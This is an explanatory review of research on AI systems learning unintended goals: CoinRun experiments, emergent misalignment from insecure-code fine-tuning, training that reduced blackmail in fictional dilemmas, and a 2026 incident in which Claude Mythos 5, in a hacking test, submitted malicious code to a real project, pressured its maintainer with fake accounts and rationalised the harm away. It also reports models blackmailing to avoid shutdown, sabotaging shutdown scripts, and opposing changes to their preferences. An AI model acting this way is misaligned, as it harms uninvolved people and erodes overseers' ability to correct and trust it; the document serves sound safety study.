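A model can have every skill its developers wanted and still use those skills for a purpose they didn't intend. Training experiments are a good way to study this because the experimenters choose the intended goal and can tell when a system misses it. They are weaker evidence of what a system's final goal is, since the same behaviour can serve many different goals.

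### Two routes to an unintended goal

The navigation app that sent a driver down an icy farm track followed its makers' instructions, but those instructions left out safety. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward misspecification if the mistake is in the reward used to train a system.

A system can also learn an unintended goal even when the reward is correct. Suppose a woman gives her dog a treat whenever it fetches her slippers, which she always leaves by the front door. The dog may learn to fetch slippers, or to fetch whatever is by the front door. Either habit gets it a treat every time, so she can't tell which one it has learned until she leaves her slippers upstairs and it brings her an umbrella from by the door.

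In goal misgeneralisation, an AI system in a new situation still has the abilities needed for the intended goal, but behaves as if it had a different goal that also led to good results in training (Shah, Varma and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022).

The reward helps to tell the two problems apart. The navigation app gets a perfect score for its icy route, so designers can solve its problem by correcting the score. A similar correction wouldn't solve the dog's problem, because its owner was already rewarding the right thing and gives no treat for the umbrella.

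### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained a neural network on 100,000 computer-generated levels. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, so the reward matched the goal. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

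The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. It had kept its skill at getting through levels but not the goal of getting the coin, if it had ever had that goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their network on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The network got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the network probably ran into most of its coins by chance. The small difference may only mean that the network was better at staying alive. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

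When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the network became much more likely to go for it. Armstrong and colleagues instead used their company's proprietary method, which let the network explore the new levels without reward and produce two hypotheses about what the reward was for. A person then chose between them by looking at two pictures. The network's score rose to 71.70%, but the company was reporting on its own product in a single game.

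The network might have learned to move right or to reach the wall, and these results can't distinguish the two because both would look the same in an ordinary level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The network reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, which suggests that it had learned to move right. But a second part of the same system, which estimates how well the game is going, gave its highest value to standing beside the wall. A coin on the screen made no noticeable difference to its estimate. The two parts had learned different things, so it is doubtful that the system had one final goal. Shah and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining goals in terms of behaviour. Their definition doesn't require a system to contain a representation of its goal or to have any "desire" to pursue it.

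In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the network treated an instrumental goal like a final one. It earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested the network with twice as many keys as chests, it took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless.

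Sometimes the training doesn't even determine what would count as a mistake. The researchers trained a network to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That was the wrong goal if the designers cared about shape but the right one if they cared about colour, and the training was consistent with both.

### When skill makes things worse

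In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the system's own growing skill created the new situation, whereas in CoinRun the researchers created it by moving the coin. They rewarded a network for chopping down trees in a small simulated forest, where new trees grew more slowly when few were left. The network was so bad at chopping at first that getting faster always brought more reward, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" called for the same behavior. Once the network became competent, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. In a version where an empty forest couldn't grow back, the network never recovered.

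More generally, a weak system may behave well because it can't yet do anything else, so its record is poor evidence of how it will behave when it is stronger.

An agent that skilfully pursues a wrong goal can also do more harm than one that pursues no goal. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. It trained alongside a bot that visited them in the correct order, and learned to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept losing points, even though it could see the losses. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. An agent that is stuck or moving at random usually scores 0 or 1, but the agent that skilfully followed the wrong bot finished well below zero.

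The same thing can happen in a language model without any reward signal. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher ten examples of how to work out a sum with two unknown numbers by asking the user for each one. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded, "What's 6?" Gopher could do the arithmetic, but the examples were also consistent with a rule that it should always ask a question first.

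Researchers designed most of these tests to trigger the problem and ran them on systems far simpler than today's leading models. The tests show that correct training can produce the wrong goal, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Flawed code and a broad change in behaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effects of further training OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples didn't discuss ethics or the future of AI. Yet when the researchers asked the resulting model open questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave answers of this kind about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers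 called this emergent misalignment.

The researchers used control conditions to isolate the cause. A model they trained on secure code didn't change in this way, so training on code alone wasn't responsible. The broad change also disappeared when they kept the flawed code but had the user ask for it for a good reason, such as a computer security class. The change seems to depend on whether the code implied that the assistant was harming an unsuspecting user or helping with a legitimate request.

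This resembles goal misgeneralisation. Two lessons, "write insecure code" and "harm the people you work for", fit the original examples equally well, and the model apparently learned some of each.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct requests for harmful help while becoming more misaligned in its answers to broader questions. This suggests that the training did not just wear away the model's earlier safety training, because a model without safety training should agree to harmful requests.

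The training might also have damaged the model's general ability. Betley and colleagues counted only coherent answers as misaligned, which excludes gibberish, but a model can stay coherent and still get worse at mathematics. Later in 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the effect in smaller open models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports instead of code. Their models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% for earlier open models trained on flawed code. So the narrow training did harm some models' ability to answer sensibly, but a model can become broadly misaligned without that harm. The effect appeared in three families of models, and an add-on that changed very little of the model was enough to cause it.

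Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the change as broad but uneven across questions. They also found that a model's internal activity in response to a question, recorded before the narrow training, helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that the training partly brings out tendencies the model already has.

It would be a mistake to conclude that these models have a final goal of harming people. A model that praises AI rule in one answer out of five and gives ordinary answers the rest of the time isn't clearly pursuing anything. (Whether errors like these are systematic or random is the subject of the next section.)

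### Training that improved behaviour

Narrow training can also improve behaviour broadly. In earlier experiments, Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and the models sometimes did very harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training such behaviour out of Anthropic's own models.

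Most of the comparisons used Claude Sonnet 4 and tested whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A million tokens of training text is about as long as several novels.

| Extra training | Share of tests in which the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of the model resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| About the same amount, with responses that discuss ethics and values | About 3% |
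| 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face a dilemma | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues gave a model about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests. This obvious method helped surprisingly little, and the model still misbehaved 15% of the time. Examples that included good reasons for resisting worked much better.

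The advice examples are the most interesting because they don't resemble the tests. A user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting around oversight, and asks the AI what to do. The AI only gives advice, whereas in the tests it has to act. Yet training on these examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about temptations like those in the tests, and the resulting model also did best on a broader check for misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's principles more closely, the rate of misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

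Training a model on cases like those in a test can also hide a problem. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on invented dilemmas of this kind, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Its low blackmail score was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, much as a full score on ordinary CoinRun levels doesn't reliably show whether a network has learned to pursue the coin.

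These results fit well with Betley's control conditions. The effects of the same insecure code depended on why the assistant wrote it, and the effects of the same good conduct depended on whether the model explained it. In both cases, the reasons for an action seem to have influenced what the model learned from it.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about AIs behaving well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned earlier from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. They found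 that Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which supports this explanation.

Developers can therefore move a capable model towards the goals they intend, though unevenly. A 19% chance of blackmail is still very high, and the researchers say that even a score of 0% on their tests wouldn't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tried. They also don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed reward; the reward itself would have to be improved.

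### The UK institute's July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered misbehaviour it hadn't been looking for in a test of how good models were at hacking. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had given the model access to the real internet and switched off some of its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

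In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted but calls the incident serious. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also judged the behaviour severe.

Mythos 5 behaved rather like Yudkowsky's imaginary Go player, which phones its opponent at night. Its task was narrow, but it used what it knew about software projects and the people who run them to look for a way to complete the task outside the exercise.

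The exercise and its instructions were partly to blame. Cyber Daily reports that the testers had set up the exercise wrongly, leaving it with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers also hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone, because they hadn't realised that models with alignment training would need to be told. But a human security tester with the same instructions would almost certainly have understood that attacking a stranger wasn't allowed.

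The incident doesn't show how often models do this. It happened in nine of 43 runs (21%), but the model had weakened safeguards and an exercise it had no obvious way to solve. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems after testers had wrongly told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Four in 481 million is less than one in 100 million, but this isn't a useful rate either, because the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar in most of those transcripts.

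### Would a smart enough system know what we want?

The incident let researchers check whether an AI system knew what its makers wanted and whether it acted on that knowledge. People often object to stories about misaligned AI by arguing that a system clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know what its makers wanted, which assumes that the system would then act on what it knew.

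Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI researchers as saying soon after the incident that they did not yet know "to what extent [Mythos 5] believed it was in a fictional test scenario". The model had described the people it was attacking as "personas", so it might have made an honest mistake.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

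With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, which it could have worked out from the facts already added, it continued in only three of 25.

Of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they said, if asked, that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

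The first part of the objection holds up fairly well, since the models could usually say what was wrong with the attack. Müller and Cannon asked why a machine could think of robbing a bank but not that stabbing someone hurts them. Mythos 5 could produce the relevant thought on request but still attacked, so the second part of the objection does not hold up.

This differs somewhat from knowing that something is wrong and not caring, because only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also tended to find reasons to dismiss the problem. It argued, for instance, that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file meant for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this, all supporting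 the conclusion that the target was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning".

The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks, and so favoured reasoning that let them continue. If so, the reward was partly at fault. They admit that their evidence is indirect, because they don't know the details of how Anthropic trained the model. The model's behaviour could reflect either a final goal of completing whatever task it is given or a habit of persistence with no stable goal behind it.

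Someone who likes the objection could reply that more intelligent models will close the gap between what they say and what they do. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack an outsider during a security exercise:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
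| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Attacks became more common from Opus 4.8 to the more capable Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, so the results don't show that more capable models behave better. GPT-5.5's score of 0% is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it saw practical difficulties, which a more capable model might overcome. Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly said that the results it was getting were fabricated.

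The Claude models that Anthropic released after Mythos 5 did much better. Anthropic may have trained them better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, a suspicion Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of its runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. AISI considers it much harder to test whether a model will misbehave than to test what it can do, and this case shows why. If a model holds back because it suspects a test, it has worked out what the testers want, but they still can't tell what it would do if it thought nobody was checking.

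## Whether more capable systems pursue goals more consistently

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its abilities in pursuit of a goal. A gifted student who starts four degrees and finishes none has plenty of general capability but not much goal-directedness. The usual argument for AI risk assumes that a very capable AI system would keep the same goal long enough to carry out a long plan, and that it would use its abilities to pursue that plan. A high score on an ability test isn't evidence of either, so researchers have to measure both separately from ability.

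Since 2023, researchers have tried several methods of measuring whether more capable systems pursue goals more consistently, and the results seem to contradict one another. These measurements can show how steady a system's behaviour is in a test, but they are weaker evidence about far more capable systems. "Consistent" also means something different in nearly every study.

### A survey on intelligence and coherence

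The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's (2023) "hot mess theory of intelligence" holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He calls an agent coherent if an observer can explain its behaviour as the pursuit of one fixed and consistent set of goals. Humans seem to be the smartest animals on Earth, he observed, yet they pursue conflicting goals, change them over time and often sabotage themselves.

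Coherence has no accepted measure, so he asked people for their impressions. He recruited 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them compiled a list of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. One person both helped write the list and ranked it. He didn't tell them his hypothesis, and nobody ranked the list by both qualities, so they had little reason to think about how the two were related.

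Within every category, the more intelligent one group considered an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to consider it. The raters also thought AI models were far less coherent than living creatures of about the same intelligence.

The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may not all have been answering the same question. Sohl-Dickstein also warned that simple behaviour may only look coherent. A crow might pursue its goals as consistently as a sea anemone does, but people understand fewer of the crow's actions. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique of his later work, noticed that the instructions combined two different questions, how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. No single goal explains everything Google does, but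 that doesn't mean its departments are working against each other.

Even if the raters were right, incoherence may not make an agent safe. One reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the post that reported the survey, pointed out that the post's argument also assumes that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is the more coherent of the two. Humans are a counterexample, because they have driven many simpler animals to extinction despite being incoherent by Sohl-Dickstein's own account.

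Sohl-Dickstein recognized that a system could become less coherent and still pursue its goals more effectively. He suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently to a goal. Suppose one system has a capability of 100 and applies 60% of it coherently, for an effective capability of 60. If its successor has a capability of 400 but applies only 30% of it coherently, its effective capability is 120, which is twice as high even though the successor is half as coherent.

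### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace these opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts. Bias is how far a model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around their own average:

error = bias² + variance

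Suppose a program is supposed to set a room to 20 degrees, and you run it ten times. If it chooses 23 degrees every time, its average is 3 degrees off, so the squared bias is 9 and the variance is 0. If it chooses 17 degrees five times and 23 degrees five times, its average is right, so the bias is 0, but every result is 3 degrees from the average, so the variance is 9. The total error is 9 either way, but only the program that always chooses 23 behaves as if its goal were a particular wrong temperature.

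Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the program that always chooses 23 and 1 for the one that scatters its choices.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, all of which are now old. The tasks included multiple-choice exams in science and general knowledge, fixing bugs in real software, and questions about AI safety. They usually ran each question at least 30 times. When asked a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time.

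The clearest result was that, on every task, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers controlled for difficulty by comparing a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much more scattered errors, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

Model size had no such consistent effect. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less scattered on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, and that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their ability to aim for the right point improved faster than their ability to move towards it reliably.

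Averaging several attempts reduces variance. For example, averaging 32 answers from o4-mini reduced the variance to about 1/32 of its original level. This is less useful when an AI agent takes actions it can't undo, such as sending an email, because it can't repeat the action and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal the AI was not trained to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

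They make an important exception for badly chosen training goals. They believe training rewarded roughly the right thing for the tasks they used. If training rewards the wrong thing, as with the navigation app that ignored safety, a more capable model may make fewer errors of other kinds, until nearly all its remaining errors come from consistently pursuing the wrong goal.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

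*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this isn't what people normally mean by "incoherent", because the measure ignores how large the errors are. A program that sets the room to 19.9 degrees half the time and 20.1 the other half is nearly perfect, but all its error is variance, so it gets the same incoherence score as the program that was 3 degrees out. A superintelligent system could succeed at almost everything and still get the highest possible score for incoherence. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

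The measure is also hard to interpret for a single yes-or-no task, because the score is always one minus the failure rate, so any rare failure looks incoherent. In the UK institute's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of 43 runs. If each of those runs counts as 1 and the others as 0, the average is 0.21, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.17, so about 79% of the error is variance. That would make the failure mostly "incoherent", though pressuring a stranger with fake accounts is fairly purposeful behaviour. In the replays where the model attacked every time, the score would be 0.

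The critique also argues that the paper is selective in what it emphasizes about model size, because in most of the experiments larger models' errors were as scattered as smaller models' errors or less so. For Gemma 3, another family of open models, the share of error due to variance fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. The critique considers the experiment with models that imitated a step-by-step program almost irrelevant to misaligned AI, since the small models missed the target through lack of ability rather than because they had a different goal.

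One of the researchers responded to the critique by saying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. The team also agreed that some of its writing had overstated the implications, and it revised its blog post.

Defending the paper, Sohl-Dickstein said that intelligence and incoherence were clearly linked in two of the three settings where the team had compared them. He concluded that greater intelligence doesn't reliably make errors more consistent. But those two settings were the opinion survey and the small imitation models. The relationship was mixed for ordinary language models, so the evidence supports his cautious conclusion but not the hot mess theory.

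He also said he would much rather have a model whose errors were nearly all variance. If such a model pursued a bad goal, its copies wouldn't all pursue the same one, and no copy would pursue it for very long. This reasonably answers the fear that thousands of copies would work together on an unintended goal, but one copy can still cause an accident. He excluded models that developers had directly trained towards a harmful goal.

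The two sides also disagree about what to expect from training. Hägele and colleagues argue that only a tiny share of the ways a system like a language model could behave amount to steadily pursuing one goal. The critique replies that the same is true of writing grammatical English, which models do very well because developers train them to. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said his point was that developers have to work to get each such property. They are working on steady goal pursuit, since a model that loses track of its goal can't finish a long job. Sohl-Dickstein thinks this work reduces the number of errors but doesn't determine which kind remain.

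### Newer tests of repeated answers

Some later studies find that models' errors repeat more than they vary. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that when a model answers the same question several times, its wrong answers agree more often than random guesses would. This tendency grows with model size, which seems to be the opposite of what the hot mess theory predicts.

Both findings could still be right. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving the right answer A seven times and the wrong answer B three times. Its wrong answers are all the same, but its most common answer is correct, so a measure that treats the most common answer as the average counts all of the model's error as variance.

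*MortarBench* (2026) tested AI agents on mortgage applications, with two versions of the documents for each question. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to get the second version wrong if it had got the first one wrong as if it had got it right. For Gemini, the ratio was 10.7. *MortarBench* concludes that nearly all the errors come from false beliefs and very few from chance. The ratios don't establish this, because random errors can also be concentrated on the same few questions. For example, a model that fails at random half the time on the hardest tenth of the questions and 1% of the time on the rest would have a ratio of about 12.

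Varied answers aren't always a sign of unstable goals either. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out that a question may be ambiguous or a model may be indifferent between the answers. In one earlier experiment, models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work, which looked like a drive to survive. The sabotage largely stopped when other researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the work.

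Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions with either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time. An even split between two positions counts as 2, and a split of 19 to 1 counts as about 1.2. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including some of the best current ones, averaged 1.06 positions. The test catches only glaring contradictions, so this doesn't prove that the models are coherent in other ways. The researchers also reanalysed the raw data from the hot mess study and found that most standard measures of consistency showed the opposite trend to the one that study reported.

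Models that researchers had made misaligned through narrow training were much less coherent, and the worst gave about 2.5 different positions per question. When the researchers asked the model trained on insecure code who it was, it gave five incompatible kinds of answer in 20 tries. Another model, which earlier researchers had described as adopting Adolf Hitler's persona, was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

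Misaligned models may not be incoherent in general. Two of the least coherent models also got much worse at school mathematics, so the training may have damaged them more broadly. In a few trials with politically slanted models, adding ordinary examples to the training data restored normal coherence. A model that picked up an unintended goal during broad, ordinary training might therefore pursue it quite consistently.

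### Whether preferences become more consistent

Researchers can also look for stable aims by asking models to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They checked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which violates a condition of the utility theorem. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three events, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

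Larger models' choices also fitted a single ranking better. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had changed, which resembles the goal integrity that Häggström expects of a superintelligence. The researchers add that this doesn't show current models actively resist such changes.

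A model can state a preference without having to act on it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models, up to GPT-5.4, carry out or at least begin the tasks they chose. The more capable models again produced fewer cycles when choosing which questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). Part of this trend comes from models that tend to pick whichever option is in a certain position, which creates cycles. When the researchers excluded the models with the strongest position bias, the trend weakened, and for choices between work assignments it was then too weak to distinguish from chance.

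Developers probably did not want some of these preferences. Models were more likely to choose the shorter of two tasks when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

A model forced to choose between two options can appear to have a preference when it is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But Graham and colleagues note that when other researchers offered GPT-4o a neutral option in comparisons between nationalities, it chose that option every time.

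A single ranking may also be the wrong way to explain the inconsistencies that remain. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain them, and found that it couldn't for any of the models or sets of choices. A person might likewise use more than one ranking, ordering holidays by price when thinking about money and by weather when thinking about the beach. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found large inconsistencies when six models estimated what someone would pay for flights, flats and hotels. The models were guessing another person's wishes, so these inconsistencies are only weak evidence about the models' own aims.

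### Ability that models don't use

An agent could rank outcomes perfectly and make no effort to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, worked out how each of seven models ranked outcomes, and these rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won.

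Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce. The models could do better, since work they did after the researchers urged them to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons. The prize did affect their work when it would fund something harmful. In that case, their work won only 40.5% of the time against work with no such prize.

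Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured unused ability more directly, by comparing what a model does with what it could do:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (achievable result − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and random choices give an average height of 15 cm. The model's accuracy at measuring single blocks suggests it could average 18 cm. If its towers average 17 cm, it has gained 2 of a possible 3 cm over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 2/3. A less capable model that could average only 16 cm scores 1 if it reaches that height.

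None of the eight models tested was clearly using its full ability on this task, and all of them measured blocks fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified set of towers, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the towers. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so goal-directedness may be a fairly stable trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" closed only part of the gap between its ability and its performance.

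These models are now far out of date. The researchers also left out models that reason at length, because those kept inventing the results of their own actions. A low score may also mean that a model is pursuing a different goal, since the test covers only the one in the prompt. If training has taught a model to keep its answers short, for example, it may stop measuring early because it is consistently pursuing brevity.

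Failure is also hard to interpret because an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability to succeed, even if it is pursuing the goal as well as it can, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out. The study therefore also looked inside the model for information about the goal. The agent tested did well when it had to reach an instrumental goal first, but irrelevant things that resembled goals affected its behaviour.

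### How the findings fit together

One system could produce nearly all of these results. For example, an AI agent that runs a small online shop might give consistent answers about which outcomes it prefers, so its preferences would contain few cycles. It might check only one supplier's prices when it could easily check five, so it would score badly for goal-directedness. And it might fail at long jobs in a different way each time, so most of its error would be variance.

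The argument for AI risk depends on more than consistent preferences. The preference studies make it harder to dismiss the idea that language models have stable values, but the writing competition gives good reason not to assume that a model will work towards whatever it ranks highly. The hot mess results make it less likely that a model like those tested would develop a goal nobody had trained for and pursue it through a very long plan. They are much less reassuring about models whose training rewarded the wrong thing, as researchers suspect happened with Mythos 5.

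Older models may have been less dangerous than their best results suggest because they left some of their ability unused. Developers could remove this protection without adding any new abilities, by training models to use more of what they already had. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers could use their measure to do this, but they think the benefit of a clearer understanding outweighs the risk.

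*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. This fits the product rule, by which a very capable system could have great influence while wasting most of its ability. Sohl-Dickstein proposed that people should worry more about a system steadily pursuing the wrong goal if intelligence and coherence began to rise together. More capable models already seem to have more consistent preferences, but the evidence that they use more of their ability to pursue those preferences is much weaker.
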